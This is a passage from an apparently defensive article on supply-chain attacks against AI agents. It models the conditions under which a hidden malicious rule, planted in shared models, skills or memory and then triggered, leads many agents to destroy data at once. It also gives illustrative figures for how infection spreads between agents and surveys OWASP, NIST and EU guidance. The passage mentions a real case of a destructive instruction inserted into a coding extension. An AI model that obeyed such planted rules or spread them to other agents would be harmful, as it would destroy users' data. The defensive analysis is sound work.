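Backups that the agent can't alter limit the damage from attacks that get past other defences. Matsuoka recommends copies that are offline or that nobody can overwrite. An attacker once used a compromised build credential to put a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's coding extension. The instruction failed only because of a syntax error.

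But restoring a backup can't make a stolen password secret again. The backup may also include a poisoned memory, an altered skill, or commands that package malware added to the agent's settings, if it was made after the attack.

### Which controls block every route

A company can't apply every control everywhere, so it needs to know which combinations are enough. Matsuoka worked this out for one disaster, in which a hidden rule makes many agents destroy data at about the same time. Six conditions must all hold:

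- a malicious rule is present
- it survives until the attacker needs it
- something triggers it
- the agent has the authority to act
- the agent can reach something worth destroying
- the victims fail to contain the damage and recover

The attack must also reach many agents. Call the six conditions together $C$. The disaster then requires

$$C \land \big[(R_I \land R_T) \lor (R_S \land R_T) \lor R_P\big],$$

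where $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". $R_I$ means that many agents received the rule in a shared component, such as a model or skill. $R_S$ means that they picked it up later, for example from shared memory. $R_T$ means that a trigger reaches many of them. $R_P$ means that infected agents pass the attack to one another.

A defender can prevent the disaster by preventing any one of the six conditions. Otherwise, they have to block either $R_T$ and $R_P$, or all three of $R_I$, $R_S$ and $R_P$. A company that carefully scans every model and skill before installation blocks only $R_I$, so an attacker can still plant the rule in shared memory.

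Some of the six conditions are easier to prevent than others. Nobody can be certain that a model contains no hidden rule, or that no trigger will reach it. Matsuoka therefore favours limiting authority and protecting recovery, since software outside the model can enforce both.

The same reasoning gives different answers for four kinds of system:

| System | Worst result that remains possible |
|---|---|
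| Chat model on one machine, without tools | Misleading text that a person acts on |
| Isolated agent whose workspace can be restored | Loss of work in that workspace until somebody restores it |
| Networked agents with shared memory and credentials, and no separate backups | Destruction across the whole group, then reinfection |
| Networked agents with signed releases, checked memory writes, restricted messages, limited permissions and protected backups | Separate failures that don't spread |

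These are deductions, and Matsuoka did not attack the four systems to check them. The analysis also treats each control as either working or absent, but real controls sometimes fail, so it is safer to block a route at more than one point. The analysis concerns destruction, and its last condition has to change for theft because backups don't undo a leak.

### A measure of how fast an attack spreads

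A single number, $R$, was enough to describe the spread of package malware, but agents in one company may differ too much for that. Matsuoka's example has two groups. Networked agents can write to shared memory and send messages, and more isolated agents use some of what they produce. Each entry in a table $B$ is the average number of agents in the column's group that one infected agent in the row's group goes on to infect before somebody removes it:

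$$B_{\text{before}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.40 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_{\text{after}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.35 & 0.08 \\ 0.10 & 0.12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All of these numbers are illustrative. Matsuoka chose them to show how the calculation works, and they don't come from any real system.

The spread measure is the table's spectral radius, written $\rho(B)$. It is the factor by which the number of newly infected agents changes in each round, once the balance between the groups has settled. Above 1, the early outbreak grows on average, and below 1 it dies out. For a table with entries $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row,

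$$\rho(B) = \frac{a + d + \sqrt{(a-d)^2 + 4bc}}{2}.$$

Before the controls, the measure is 1.092. Neither group could sustain the outbreak alone, since 0.75 and 0.45 are both below 1. But networked agents infect isolated ones, which infect networked ones, so the total grows by about 9% a round. After the controls, the measure is 0.381, so 100 new infections would lead to about 38 in the next round, then 15, then 6.

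Isolation accounts for only part of the drop, because the example also assumes that the company quarantines imported material, prevents changes to stored settings and removes infected agents faster. If only the two figures for infection between the groups changed, to 0.08 and 0.10, the measure would be 0.775. The outbreak would still die out, but more slowly.

The measure covers only infection that spreads between agents, so an altered skill that 100,000 people install directly could harm all of them even if $\rho(B)$ were zero.

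### What official guidance asks for

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has published an *Agentic Skills Top 10*. According to Trent, the list ranks malicious skills and supply-chain compromise as critical risks. It also includes skills with too many permissions, weak isolation and instructions from untrusted outside sources. AIR's test skill relied on such instructions.

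NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is broader and voluntary. It calls for organisations to have policies for the risks of third-party software and data, and plans for when a high-risk outside component fails. It leaves the choice of scanner, waiting period and permissions to each organisation.

Bhardwaj reads Article 17 of the EU's AI Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to manage supply-chain risk, although the article is mainly about quality management.

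Following any of this guidance requires knowing which components an agent uses. The Hacker News recommends that companies first find what is already running, because people installed most add-ons without a review. The CycloneDX standard provides a common format for listing software components and now covers AI components too. SkillFortify can produce such a list for skills, but it will have gaps wherever authors don't record what their skills depend on.
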